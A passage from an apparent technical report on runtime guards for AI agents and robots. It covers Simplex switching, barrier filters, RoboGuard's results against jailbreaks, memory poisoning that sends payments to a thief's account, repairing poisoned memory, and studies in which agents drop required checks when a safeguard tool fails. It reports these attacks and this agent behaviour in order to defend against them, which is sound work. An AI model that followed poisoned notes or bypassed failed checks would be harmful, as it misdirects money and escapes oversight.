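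The increase in computation is clearer, with guarded agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as unguarded ones. Sah and colleagues report that agents still completed roughly 5 to 21 per cent of tasks after a block. When the verifier rejected an agent three times in a row, it returned the same reason each time, so more retries were unlikely to help.

Agent-C, VeriGuard and Soteria lost much less useful work or gained some. One likely reason is that they mostly ran on stronger models, but model size does not explain the whole difference. With Qwen3-32B, an open model not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks completed within the policy from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent. It checked calls with a logic solver instead of the model's own judgement. The studies define violations differently, so their completion rates are not directly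 comparable.

Stronger models also complete fewer tasks with a guardrail. On Soteria's tasks with files, documents and commands, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent without a guardrail and 18.6 per cent with Soteria, although more of its work with Soteria was within the rules. Whether the unguarded agent's extra results were worth having depends on which rule it broke. A file that the agent saved without reading it back may be fine, but a payment that skipped the register check is a risk even if the money reached the supplier.

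False alarms also take staff time. AEGIS flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless calls. If the monitor wrongly holds genuine payments at that rate and one payment in 10,000 goes to a thief, employees will review about 120 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. That is likely to cause confirmation fatigue. The register rule should interrupt employees less often, because it holds a payment only when the account differs from the one on record.

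## Keeping robots safe when their instructions or stored maps are wrong

When a robot is heading towards a person, the protection has to act while the brakes can still stop the robot in time, even if the agent directing it has retrieved a false note or is relying on a wrong map. Refusing the robot's next command doesn't stop it, because it is already moving. There is also no time for a person to check the command, whereas a monitor can hold a doubtful payment for an hour while someone phones the supplier.

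One example is a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A language model plans its trips using staff requests, its memory and a stored map, and ordinary control software turns the plan into motion.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture that Sha and colleagues presented for factories has four parts. The complex controller, which on the hospital robot is the language model and its planning software, does the useful work, but nobody has fully verified it. The safety controller is a much simpler backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) requires it to be formally verified and therefore free of logical and implementation errors. On the robot, it applies the brakes until the robot stops. A monitor tracks the robot's position and speed, and a switching rule determines which controller drives the motors.

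Hobbs and colleagues describe a switching rule that runs at every control step:

1. Calculate the state the robot would reach if it carried out the complex controller's command for one step.
2. Check whether the backup could still keep the robot safe from that state.
3. If it could, pass the command on. Otherwise, let the backup take over.

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, every accepted command and every backup action leads to another such state. This holds even if the complex controller is following an attacker's note.

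*S3A* (2012) uses Simplex against malware that has infected the complex controller. It also describes a version that runs the safety controller and the switching rule on a separate chip. Without this separation, an attacker who took over the planner's computer might also be able to turn off the monitor.

Braking is an easy backup to verify on a wheeled robot, but many other backups are harder to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup during operation instead of verifying it in advance. In designs of this type, the backup keeps proposing a path to a safe resting state, and the monitor checks each proposal. If the backup cannot find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, neural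 networks control a group of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the aircraft do not collide.

Designers must also decide when the complex controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, a planner that follows a false note will probably repeat the command, and the robot will alternate between driving and braking. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a staff member having checked the robot.

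### The recoverable set

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment, but this test is too weak for a moving machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not yet hit the wall, even though it certainly will.

The switching rule therefore uses the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of admissible states such that the backup, starting from any of them, keeps all future states in the set. The set depends on the backup, so a robot with better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

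For the hospital robot, the set follows from its stopping distance. Suppose it travels at *v* = 1.5 m/s, its brakes slow it by *b* = 3 m/s², and *τ* = 0.2 seconds pass before a braking command takes effect. It then needs

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 0.300 + 0.375 = 0.675 m

to stop. A state is recoverable if the distance *D* to the nearest obstacle is at least the stopping distance for the current speed.

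A real monitor checks at intervals, so it needs a margin for what can happen between checks. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one interval. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s, the robot can get 0.15 m closer before the next check. Handing control to the backup at 0.825 m is then early enough.

### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

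Aviation engineers have turned this design into a published standard. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, covers aircraft that contain functions nobody has verified by the usual methods, including machine learning. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, so a hospital robot doesn't have to comply, but its requirements make a useful checklist.

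F3269 calls the unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The designer sets a trigger threshold, which activates a recovery function when crossed, and an outer bound, beyond which the protection has failed. For the hospital robot, the threshold would be 0.825 m from the obstacle at full speed, and the outer bound would be contact with it.

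The standard also makes the designer work out where the protection applies. Let *D*_M be the set of operating conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*_RF the set in which some recovery function can keep the system safe. The protection covers only

*D*_RTA = *D*_M ∩ *D*_RF

which is the set of conditions that belong to both. If the robot's scanner works in every corridor but its brakes have passed tests only on level floors, ramps are outside the coverage, and the designer must keep the robot off them. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

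Another requirement is that the monitor and the recovery functions use only data that the designer has good evidence for or that the input manager has checked. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, engineers who worked on the revision, stress that designers must protect the monitor in particular from corruption by unassured data. A stored map that the agent can edit is unassured data, as are the agent's notes.

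F3269 advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. A robot whose planner is often misled may stop safely every time without delivering any medicine.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch has only two settings, so a robot close to the boundary may brake harder than it needs to. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. The designer chooses a safety margin *h* that depends on the robot's state, and a filter changes commands so that *h* never becomes negative. For the hospital robot, *h* can be the distance that would be left in front of the obstacle if the robot braked fully from now on. At a steady speed, this is

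*h* = *D* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*b*)

The states in which *h* is zero or more are the recoverable set from before. To keep the robot among them, it is enough that *h* never falls at the moment when it is zero. Filters usually also limit how fast it may fall earlier:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. At a steady 1.5 m/s, *h* falls by 1.5 metres per second. With *α* = 1 per second, the filter permits this only while *h* is at least 1.5 m, so it begins to slow the robot 2.175 m from the obstacle. With *α* = 10 per second, it begins to slow the robot only at 0.825 m and then brakes much harder.

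Several commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the planner wanted:

*u*_act = the command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*_des)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

If the planner's command *u*_des already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. If the planner commands a steady speed but the condition requires a deceleration of at least 0.4 m/s², the filter slows the robot at exactly that rate.

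The guarantee also assumes that the robot can always carry out some command that satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the properties a designer has to establish. If the engineers assumed braking of 3 m/s² and a wet floor allows only 2 m/s², the true stopping distance at full speed is 0.8625 m, and the filter will act too late.

### A correct filter with a wrong map

Suppose somebody has moved a medicine cabinet in a corridor so that it stands 1 m closer to the robot than the stored map shows. The robot approaches at 1.5 m/s, and the filter takes *D* from the map. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the filter does not change the planner's commands until *h* reaches zero.

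When the robot touches the cabinet, the distance according to the map is still 1 m. The filter calculates

*h* = 1 − 0.675 = 0.325 m

and leaves the command unchanged. The robot hits the cabinet at full speed while the filter's own figures show 32.5 cm to spare.

The assumption that *D* was the true distance to the obstacle was false. The mathematics and software were correct, and the speed, delay and braking were as assumed. The *h* that the filter calculated never became negative, as the proof guarantees.

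Much smaller errors are also enough to cause a collision:

| Obstacle is closer than on the map by | True distance when the filter orders braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.675 m | none |
| 0.1 m | 0.575 m | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.475 m | 1.10 m/s |
| 0.375 m | 0.300 m | 1.50 m/s |

With a map error of 10 cm, the robot still hits the cabinet at about half its original speed, because most of the slowing happens in the last few centimetres. A smaller *α* would make the robot slow down earlier, but it would still be moving when it reached the cabinet, because the filter is designed to stop it at the cabinet's mapped position.

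The designers could add a fixed buffer to the stopping distance. This suits errors with a known limit, such as a few centimetres of uncertainty about the robot's position. A 1 m buffer would have prevented this collision, but it would also stop the robot a metre short of every counter where it makes deliveries. An attacker who can edit the map could also introduce a 2 m error, which the buffer would be too small to cover.

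The filter behaves the same way whether a porter moved the cabinet or an attacker changed the map. The system that rescued the F-16 pilot also depends on its terrain map, so its requirements cover the map's accuracy and resolution.

The input manager in F3269 might not catch the error either. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass reading above 360 degrees, but a cabinet 9 m along a corridor is as plausible as one at 8 m. It also compares independent measurements of the same thing, which would reveal the error if the robot had a second source for the distance.

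### What live sensing changes

A laser scanner that measures the distance ahead is such a source. Suppose the filter always uses the shorter of the map and scanner distances. When the robot is 0.675 m from the cabinet, the map gives 1.675 m, but the scanner gives the correct distance. The filter uses the scanner's figure and triggers full braking, and the robot stops in time. If processing the scan adds 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance grows by 0.15 m, so the scanner has to detect obstacles reliably from at least 0.825 m away.

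The guarantee no longer depends on the map being right, but it now depends on the scanner detecting every obstacle within that distance. The scanner could miss a glass door or a table top above the laser beam. Adding an identical scanner with the same software helps little, because it is likely to miss them too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, makes the general point that copies of a component share its design faults, while different algorithms or types of sensor have fewer faults in common.

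Using the shorter distance also limits what an attacker can do with a false map. The robot still stops for real obstacles its scanner can see, even if the attacker has removed them from the map. Adding imaginary obstacles makes the robot stop where it could have continued, and an attacker could halt deliveries by filling the map with imaginary cabinets. The same principle could apply to origin labels, so that an entry from an untrusted source can make the robot more cautious but never less.

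Frequent false stops are also a safety problem, since people turn off systems that get in their way. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

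Some limits exist only in stored data. If a ward is closed because of an infection, its corridor looks the same to a laser scanner as any other, so live sensing can't correct a false note that the ward has reopened. The robot needs a source that the agent cannot edit, such as the hospital's list of closed areas, just as the purchasing agent needs the supplier register.

### RoboGuard

A braking filter also cannot detect whether the trip itself is harmful. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming people, and a list of the robot's functions. During operation, RoboGuard also receives the robot's world model, a graph of known places and objects.

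A second language model, which never sees the user's messages, applies each rule to the current world model and writes the results as constraints in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of actions. One constraint might forbid going to region 3 because a person is there. Ordinary software then checks the planned actions against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot follows it. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them.

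Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the first model proposed. The proof doesn't cover whether the second model wrote the right constraints, and the failures in their tests came from wrong ones. In some scenes, for example, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

They tested RoboGuard mainly in simulation, with GPT-4o both as the planner and as the model that writes the constraints. The harmful tasks included entering a dangerous area, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The attacks were jailbreaks, meaning messages written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Each row below covers 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment:

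| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak from a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak optimised against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Optimised against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| Same, with access to the world model | – | 2.9% |
| Same, with access to the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

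According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 3 per cent of attacks succeed against RoboGuard, but this is true only when attackers cannot see the constraints. RoboGuard allowed all ten harmless tasks. Its results depend heavily on the second model reasoning step by step. In the office environment, attacks succeeded in 4.3 per cent of cases with this reasoning and 12.8 per cent without it.

The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a physical robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a depth camera and a laser scanner. They tried 35 harmful requests. The optimised jailbreaks always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot could still do all ten harmless tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues say the result was better than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. The sample is also small. Even if the 35 requests were a random sample of the attacks a robot will face,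 the true success rate could be as high as about 8 per cent.

In one demonstration, the planner had instructions to find a person and collide with them. The world model contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the model, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away. If false data had kept the person out of the world model, RoboGuard would not have written that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as a limitation and say addressing it requires safeguards for perception. All their attacks came through the user's messages, so the success rates don't measure how well RoboGuard handles false maps or poisoned memory.

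RoboGuard is also too slow to replace a braking filter. Each check takes one language model call, which uses about 4,300 tokens on average. If the call lasts one second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, more than twice its stopping distance. A robot therefore needs RoboGuard or something similar to check its plan and a filter to check its motion. Bensalem and colleagues cite recent work that puts control barrier functions inside a language model's planning loop without reducing the share of tasks completed.

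### Evidence on poisoned robot memory

There is little direct evidence on what happens when someone poisons a robot's memory. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems with bodies and defences against them, cites AgentPoison, whose tests included an autonomous driving agent. It also cites a study in which agents became less safe as their memories filled with records of unrelated tasks, which suggests that some of the risk exists even without an attacker.

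The survey warns that if a robot remembers its users' preferences, a poisoned memory could make it repeat the same unsafe movement. This is a reasonable inference from the results on software agents, but no one seems to have published an experiment that poisoned a physical robot's persistent memory and recorded how the robot moved in later sessions.

The success rates from *MemoryDojo* or the sleeper-memory study cannot fill this gap. A robot may correct a false entry as soon as its sensors contradict it, which an agent handling invoices can't do. But a robot also processes nearby speech and the text on signs and labels, so an attacker may have more ways to reach its memory. An experiment would have to measure whether the false entry is stored, whether it survives new sensor data, whether the planner uses it and whether the filter stops the resulting motion.

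### The wrong medicine without a collision

Suppose the robot's memory contains a false note that the patient in room 12 has moved to room 15. The robot takes the medicine to room 15, keeps its distance from everyone on the way and stops gently beside the wrong bed. Its margin *h* stays positive throughout. The trip is physically safe but semantically unsafe, meaning that the robot does the wrong thing even though it moves correctly.

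No braking filter can prevent this, because the distance to the bed is the same whoever is lying in it. RoboGuard could in principle have a rule about medicines, but it would apply the rule to a world model that contains the false room number. A better protection is a lock on the medicine tray that opens only if the code on the patient's wristband matches the one on the package. Like the register rule for payments, this check depends on a record that the agent cannot change.

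A robot may also carry out the right task unsafely, for example by bringing a glass of water to the right patient but pushing it into the patient's hand too hard. Bensalem and colleagues propose separate layers of assurance for such cases. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three residents, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. Checking the plan against the rest periods needs only the request and the house rules, while limiting the force of the arm needs measurements during the handover. Somebody has rearranged the furniture in one room, so the robot's old map is wrong, and the robot sends the problem back to the planner with an updated one. The paper presents an argument and no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such a robot would work.

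### When stopping is not safe

The hospital robot has a good backup because it can stand still on a level floor for as long as necessary. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup may instead be a circle that it can follow safely until someone decides what to do.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous when it is in the middle of a task. If an arm is lifting a patient, cutting the power could drop them, and freezing the arm would leave them hanging. Such a robot needs a backup that lowers the load before stopping, and the engineers have to calculate the recoverable set for that whole procedure. Even the delivery robot can cause harm by stopping in front of an emergency exit.

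A recovery manoeuvre can itself be unsafe, for example when a robot is attached to another machine. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe interlock monitors, which detect such conditions. The F-16 system does not start a recovery during aerial refuelling for this sort of reason.

Software agents have a similar problem when a transaction is half finished, as in the purchase that failed after the deposit had been paid. If an agent moves money between two accounts in separate steps, stopping after the first can leave the money in neither. The designer has to mark the points where the agent can safely stop and provide a way to finish or reverse the work from any other point.

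Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style interceptor for software agents. It compares each tool call with the agent's stated intention, tracks what the agent has already done and ends the run if necessary. They tested the idea on recorded runs in which agents had failed. It would have caught the violations they had observed, with no false alarms on harmless runs, but only one of their four tasks was harmless. Replaying a recording also can't show what an agent would have done after the interceptor blocked a call, or what state an early stop would have left behind.

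### Why most tools have no recoverable set

Calculating the robot's recoverable set required three numbers and a law of motion. To do the same for a tool call, an engineer would need a description of the relevant state, a model that predicts how each action changes that state, and a backup that provably keeps it within limits. Most tools lack at least the predictive model. No equation predicts what a supplier will do after receiving an email, or who will copy a file once the agent has shared it.

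There are exceptions where the state is a number that the company controls. Suppose the company wants to keep at least €10,000 in its account. The margin is then

*h* = balance − payments already approved − €10,000

With a balance of €50,000 and approved payments of €25,000, *h* is €15,000. A monitor that refuses any payment larger than *h* keeps the account above the limit, as long as every payment passes through the monitor and no other charges reach the account. Similar margins work for storage space or the number of emails sent per hour.

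But even here, the filter's method of choosing the closest permitted command doesn't transfer well. A robot that slows from 1.5 m/s to 1.1 still reaches the ward. If an invoice is for €20,000 and the limit is €15,000, paying the closest permitted amount leaves the invoice partly unpaid and may confuse the supplier. Closeness is no use for account numbers, since paying the account whose number is nearest to the right one would be as bad as paying the thief. A monitor for tool calls therefore usually has to allow, hold or refuse the call without changing it.

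## Removing a poisoned memory and repairing what it caused

Suppose the company started using the purchasing agent before it had a runtime monitor. The agent has paid two of the supplier's invoices, €20,000 in June and €12,000 in July, to the thief's account 222. It has also written a summary of supplier details and copied it to a scheduling agent, which prepares the following month's payment list. In August the supplier asks where its money is.

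The company should first stop both agents from taking consequential actions, then identify the bad entry, find all entries derived from it, and revoke them all. It can then trace the actions these entries influenced, compensate for them where possible, and test both agents before restarting them. It should call the bank immediately, before finishing the other steps, because the thief may not have withdrawn the July payment yet.

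### Stopping the agents and finding the note

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable because its next tool call may contradict what it just said. The company should instead withdraw the agents' access to the bank and hold any pending emails or payments. The scheduling agent has not paid anyone, but its August list contains account 222, and an employee might work from that list. The company should copy the memory and the logs before anyone edits the memory, because the later steps depend on them.

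If the software logged which entries the agent retrieved in each session, investigators can look for entries retrieved in both of the sessions that led to the two payments. Without such a log, they have to search the memory for "222", which would miss a note that gives only the changed digits of a longer account number. They can ask the agent why it chose the account, but should treat its answer only as a lead.

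### Weakening suspect entries

Sometimes a company knows that its agent's memory is poisoned but cannot find the entry responsible. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose DREAM, which gradually lowers the weight of suspect entries so that the agent stops retrieving them. It adds a little random noise to each entry's vector and scores how well the entry withstands this, partly by whether the disturbed vector stays closer to the original than to the average of the whole memory. An entry is suspect if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Its weight *w* then shrinks:

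*w*_new = *w* × *e*^(−*λ*), where *λ* = *λ*₀(1 + *ks*)(1 − *c*)

Here *s* is the suspicion accumulated against the entry and *c* is its past usefulness, both between 0 and 1. With the health-record agent's settings, *λ*₀ = 0.4 and *k* = 10, an entry with full suspicion (*s* = 1) and no past usefulness (*c* = 0) keeps 1.2 per cent of its weight after one round.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini. "Accuracy" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent got right.

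| Attack and task | Attack success: without DREAM | with DREAM | Accuracy: without DREAM | with DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| MINJA, health records | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

Liu and colleagues do not count how many genuine entries DREAM weakened by mistake, so accuracy is the only indication of these mistakes. Accuracy on general questions fell from 61.2 to 32.4 per cent when *k* rose from 15 to 25, which they attribute to the loss of useful entries. With a different search method, DREAM's accuracy on these questions was 36.5 per cent, lower than with any of the four other defences they tested.

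The threshold is also likely to catch some genuine entries. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21 per cent of entries fall below the threshold even when none are poisoned. An entry's suspicion halves in each round it passes, but its weight recovers only if past tasks have shown it to be useful. A genuine entry that the agent rarely needs could therefore lose weight permanently.

The results are also sensitive to the settings. On health records, the attack succeeded about 2 per cent of the time with *λ*₀ = 0.6, 99 per cent with 0.7 or 0.8, and less than 1 per cent with 0.9. The main results use the settings that gave the best accuracy on the same tasks, so a new deployment may do worse.

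DREAM would probably not find the note about account 222. A sentence with the thief's account number has almost the same vector as one with the supplier's, so the noise test has little basis for distinguishing them. DREAM also counts an entry as useful when the agent retrieves it for a task that succeeds, and both payments to the thief were reported as successful. Lowering weights may limit further damage from cruder attacks during an investigation, but the company still has to find the note.

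### Copies that survive deletion

By August, deleting the note removes only one of several records that contain the false account:

| Place | What may remain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's later notes | "Paid the June invoice to account 222 without problems" | Revoke the notes and record the fraud separately |
| Summaries | The supplier list with account 222 | Rebuild the list from clean entries |
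| Search index | The deleted note's text and vector | Rebuild the index and search it again |
| Cached prompts | An open session that has already loaded the note | End the session and clear the cache |
| Learned procedures | A payment skill with the account number filled in | Withdraw the skill |
| The scheduling agent | The copied summary and any notes based on it | Repeat the whole search there |

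Ding and colleagues find that memory systems usually treat deletion as a change to one index. They cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether changes and removals reach dependent entries. The memory systems scored 3 per cent on one group of tasks and 1 per cent on another.

One repair method in the survey, by Zhao and colleagues, withdraws every derived entry as soon as somebody deletes or invalidates its source, and republishes an entry only after validating a new version. This requires a record of which entries were derived from which sources. Inherited origin labels supply part of that record. They show that a summary derives from an untrusted source, but may not identify which one. If the system kept no such record, the safest course is to rebuild every summary written since the agent first read the web page. The company also needs to know which other agents received copies.

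### Revoked entries that still reach the agent

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid and keep it, which preserves evidence for investigators. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether this mark stops the entry from reaching the agent. The researchers loaded an old policy that permitted something harmful and a replacement that forbade it, then asked an ordinary question. An agent then received whatever the memory returned and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study covered five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee), nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

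Revocation failed in three ways. When the systems had to infer from plain text that a policy had changed, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded none of the nine revocations. Zep recorded six but did not show the application that the entries had been revoked. Graphiti recorded four and did show this, but its ordinary search still returned revoked entries.

The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too broad. When the researchers entered the revocation explicitly, langmem and cognee deleted the old policy, and mem0 hid it unless someone changed a setting. Zep has no way to enter a revocation explicitly.

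The researchers measured the agent's actions on Graphiti and on mem0 with that setting changed. Both returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials:

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked entries before the agent reads them | 0% |

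The instruction helped little because the agent received only the text of the two policies, without the mark showing which one was revoked. The check on the action had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies. The rate of unsafe actions also varied widely by scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 81 per cent of trials when the system prompt contained no rule against it, but in 3.9 per cent in a scenario about transfers above a limit, where the prompt forbade it.

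The filter did not catch decisions that agents had made under the revoked policy if those decisions were stored as valid current entries. In an extension using Graphiti, one agent followed the revoked policy and recorded its decision, and a new agent then did a related task. When the software stored every decision directly, the new agent acted unsafely in 71.6 per cent of runs despite the filter. When Graphiti's normal process chose what to keep, only 22 of 358 decisions remained as current entries, and the rate was 7.5 per cent. The purchasing agent's note about its "successful" June payment records such a decision, so the company has to revoke the note as well.

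Shen and colleagues also built a guard that withholds revoked entries and, when two dated entries conflict, withholds the older one. They tested it on an organisation's own old policies, where age is a reasonable guide to which entry to withhold. But if a thief adds a false bank account number to the memory, the same rule could withhold the genuine number because it is older. The company should therefore explicitly mark the false note and all its copies, and filter out marked entries whenever any agent reads the memory.

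### Linking each payment to the entries behind it

The supplier's complaint revealed two payments, but the note may have influenced other actions. To find them, investigators need a record that leads from a memory entry to its effects. In the design that Ding and colleagues set out, every entry carries its sources, the authority that lets it influence actions, and a link to the decisions and outside effects it has influenced. Each action in turn carries references to the entries that justified it. For the June payment, the record might contain:

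- the effect: €20,000 to account 222, with the bank's reference number
- the entries used: note 57, "The supplier now uses account 222"
- the source of note 57: a web page the agent opened on 12 May
- the authority: an employee's request of 2 June and the version of the payment permission then in force

Let *J*(*x*) be the entries recorded for action *x*, and *D*(*e*) everything derived from entry *e*, directly or through other entries. The actions to review after a bad entry *e* are then

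Affected(*e*) = all *x* for which *J*(*x*) contains *e* or a member of *D*(*e*)

For note 57, this might return nine actions: the two payments, an item on the August list, and six emails. A person can read nine records in an hour. If a colleague received the false account number in one of the emails, the search has to continue in that colleague's files. The search will also return actions that the note did not affect if the software records every entry in the prompt.

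The software has to save these references when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. Few systems seem to do so. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 expose any rollback mechanism. That count combines restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an effect outside the agent, the last of which they consider rarer still. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete census, so the figure shows where research is thin but doesn't measure what companies have built.

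Benchmarks have the same gap. The survey found none that tests memory-guided actions together with revocation or rollback. Such a test would, for example, withdraw the permission behind an earlier payment and check whether the system traced and repaired the payment's effects.

Once the list is complete, employees can begin compensation by asking the bank to recall both payments, correcting the emails, and paying the supplier the €32,000 it is still owed. They should do this without the agents, because nobody has tested the agents' memories yet.

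### Testing before the restart

The company can test copies of both agents with a simulated payment tool. A new invoice from the supplier should lead to account 111, and the scheduling agent's new list should contain the same number. The testers should also ask about the supplier indirectly and under other names, because Ding and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues in which such questions brought back supposedly deleted information. They should also ask about genuine facts, such as delivery terms, to check whether the repair removed too much.

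One agent's approval of another's answer is weak evidence if they share a memory. Shen and colleagues had a reviewing agent answer a differently worded question from the same memory store, without seeing the acting agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the acting agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. The testers should compare the answers with the supplier register instead.

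### What a restart can repeat or restore

Restoring a backup from before 12 May would remove the note and every copy made since, but it would also remove the record of all invoices paid since then. The agent could treat those invoices as unpaid and pay them again. Ding and colleagues describe this danger, drawing on work by Zheng and colleagues. After a restore, an agent tends to produce requests that differ slightly from the originals, so the receiving service may treat a repeated payment as a new one. An idempotency key would stay the same if it were based on the invoice number, but not if it were computed from the request's full text.

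Restoring a backup can also bring back outdated permissions. The backup may still list an employee who left in June as an approver, or show a single-use approval as unused after the agent has used it. The company should keep the payment history, the record of used approvals and the current permissions outside anything it rolls back. After a restore, the agent's software would reuse the recorded results of completed payments instead of paying again, and would look up the current permissions.

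### Agents that drop a check when a tool fails

Agents also recover during ordinary work, whenever a tool fails and they look for another way to finish the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the failed tool was a safeguard. The agents had to back up files before changing them, scan files before uploading them, or validate access before querying a database. The researchers ran 756 trials with seven models and made tools fail temporarily in some of the trials.

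When the faults targeted the protective tool, agents lost the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs. With randomly placed faults, they lost it in 9 of 247, partly because fewer of those runs encountered a fault. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a company that checks only results would not notice the lost protection. Even without faults, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs, so instructions alone were unreliable.

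An attacker can exploit this without planting any text. If the company's supplier register shares a usage quota with another program, an attacker who controls that program could exhaust the quota. The purchasing agent might then take the account number from its notes. Telling the agent that the check has failed isn't enough. In 68 runs of another experiment, a verification tool correctly reported that protection was missing, and the agents continued without it.

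ARGUS, a defence by Ma and colleagues, attaches each security condition to an action, so the condition still applies if the agent reaches that action by a different route. It accepts evidence only for the exact item checked, so a file that changes after its scan must be scanned again. An agent may propose a different route, which ARGUS first tries on copies of the data. It then checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

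In 864 further runs with four models, agents lost protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it. Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly placed gate should achieve this, so the result provides little evidence about routes that bypass the gate.

When faults were present and the gate only blocked actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained which condition was missing and how to meet it, the model completed 21 of 33 with the protection still in place. The gain varied between models, and one that rarely failed under blocking had little room to improve.

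ARGUS can also recheck authority, which matters when a company has withdrawn permissions during an incident. In scripted tests that included payments, the researchers changed or withdrew an authorisation after the system had approved a plan. The version that checked current authority before acting rejected all 112 outdated operations, while the version that relied on the earlier approval rejected none. No language model planned these payments, and the money existed only in a local test ledger.

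The protection covers only operations that pass through ARGUS. If another program sends the scheduling agent's list directly to the bank, the company has to route that program's operations through ARGUS too before restoring either agent's access.

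## Judging the evidence: test results, failure rates and combined bounds

Before the company gives the repaired agents access to the bank again, it has to decide how much to trust the published test results. Tests of several defences recorded no successful attacks or no loss of protection, including 576 runs of ARGUS and 4,032 of TMA-NM. A defence that sometimes fails can still get through a test without failing, so the company first needs to work out how high the failure rate could be despite such a result.

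### What zero failures can show

If a defence fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 4,032 trials with no failures, the limit is about 0.074 per cent. A defence that failed more often than this would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every trial. The result is therefore consistent with about seven failures in 10,000 decisions like those tested.

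| Clean result | Trials | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in 10,000 similar decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard on a physical robot | 35 | 8.2% | 820 |
| TMA-NM, each form of laundering | 192 | 1.5% | 155 |
| ARGUS | 576 | 0.52% | 52 |
| TMA-NM, largest study | 4,032 | 0.074% | 7 |
| Needed to support one in a million | about 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

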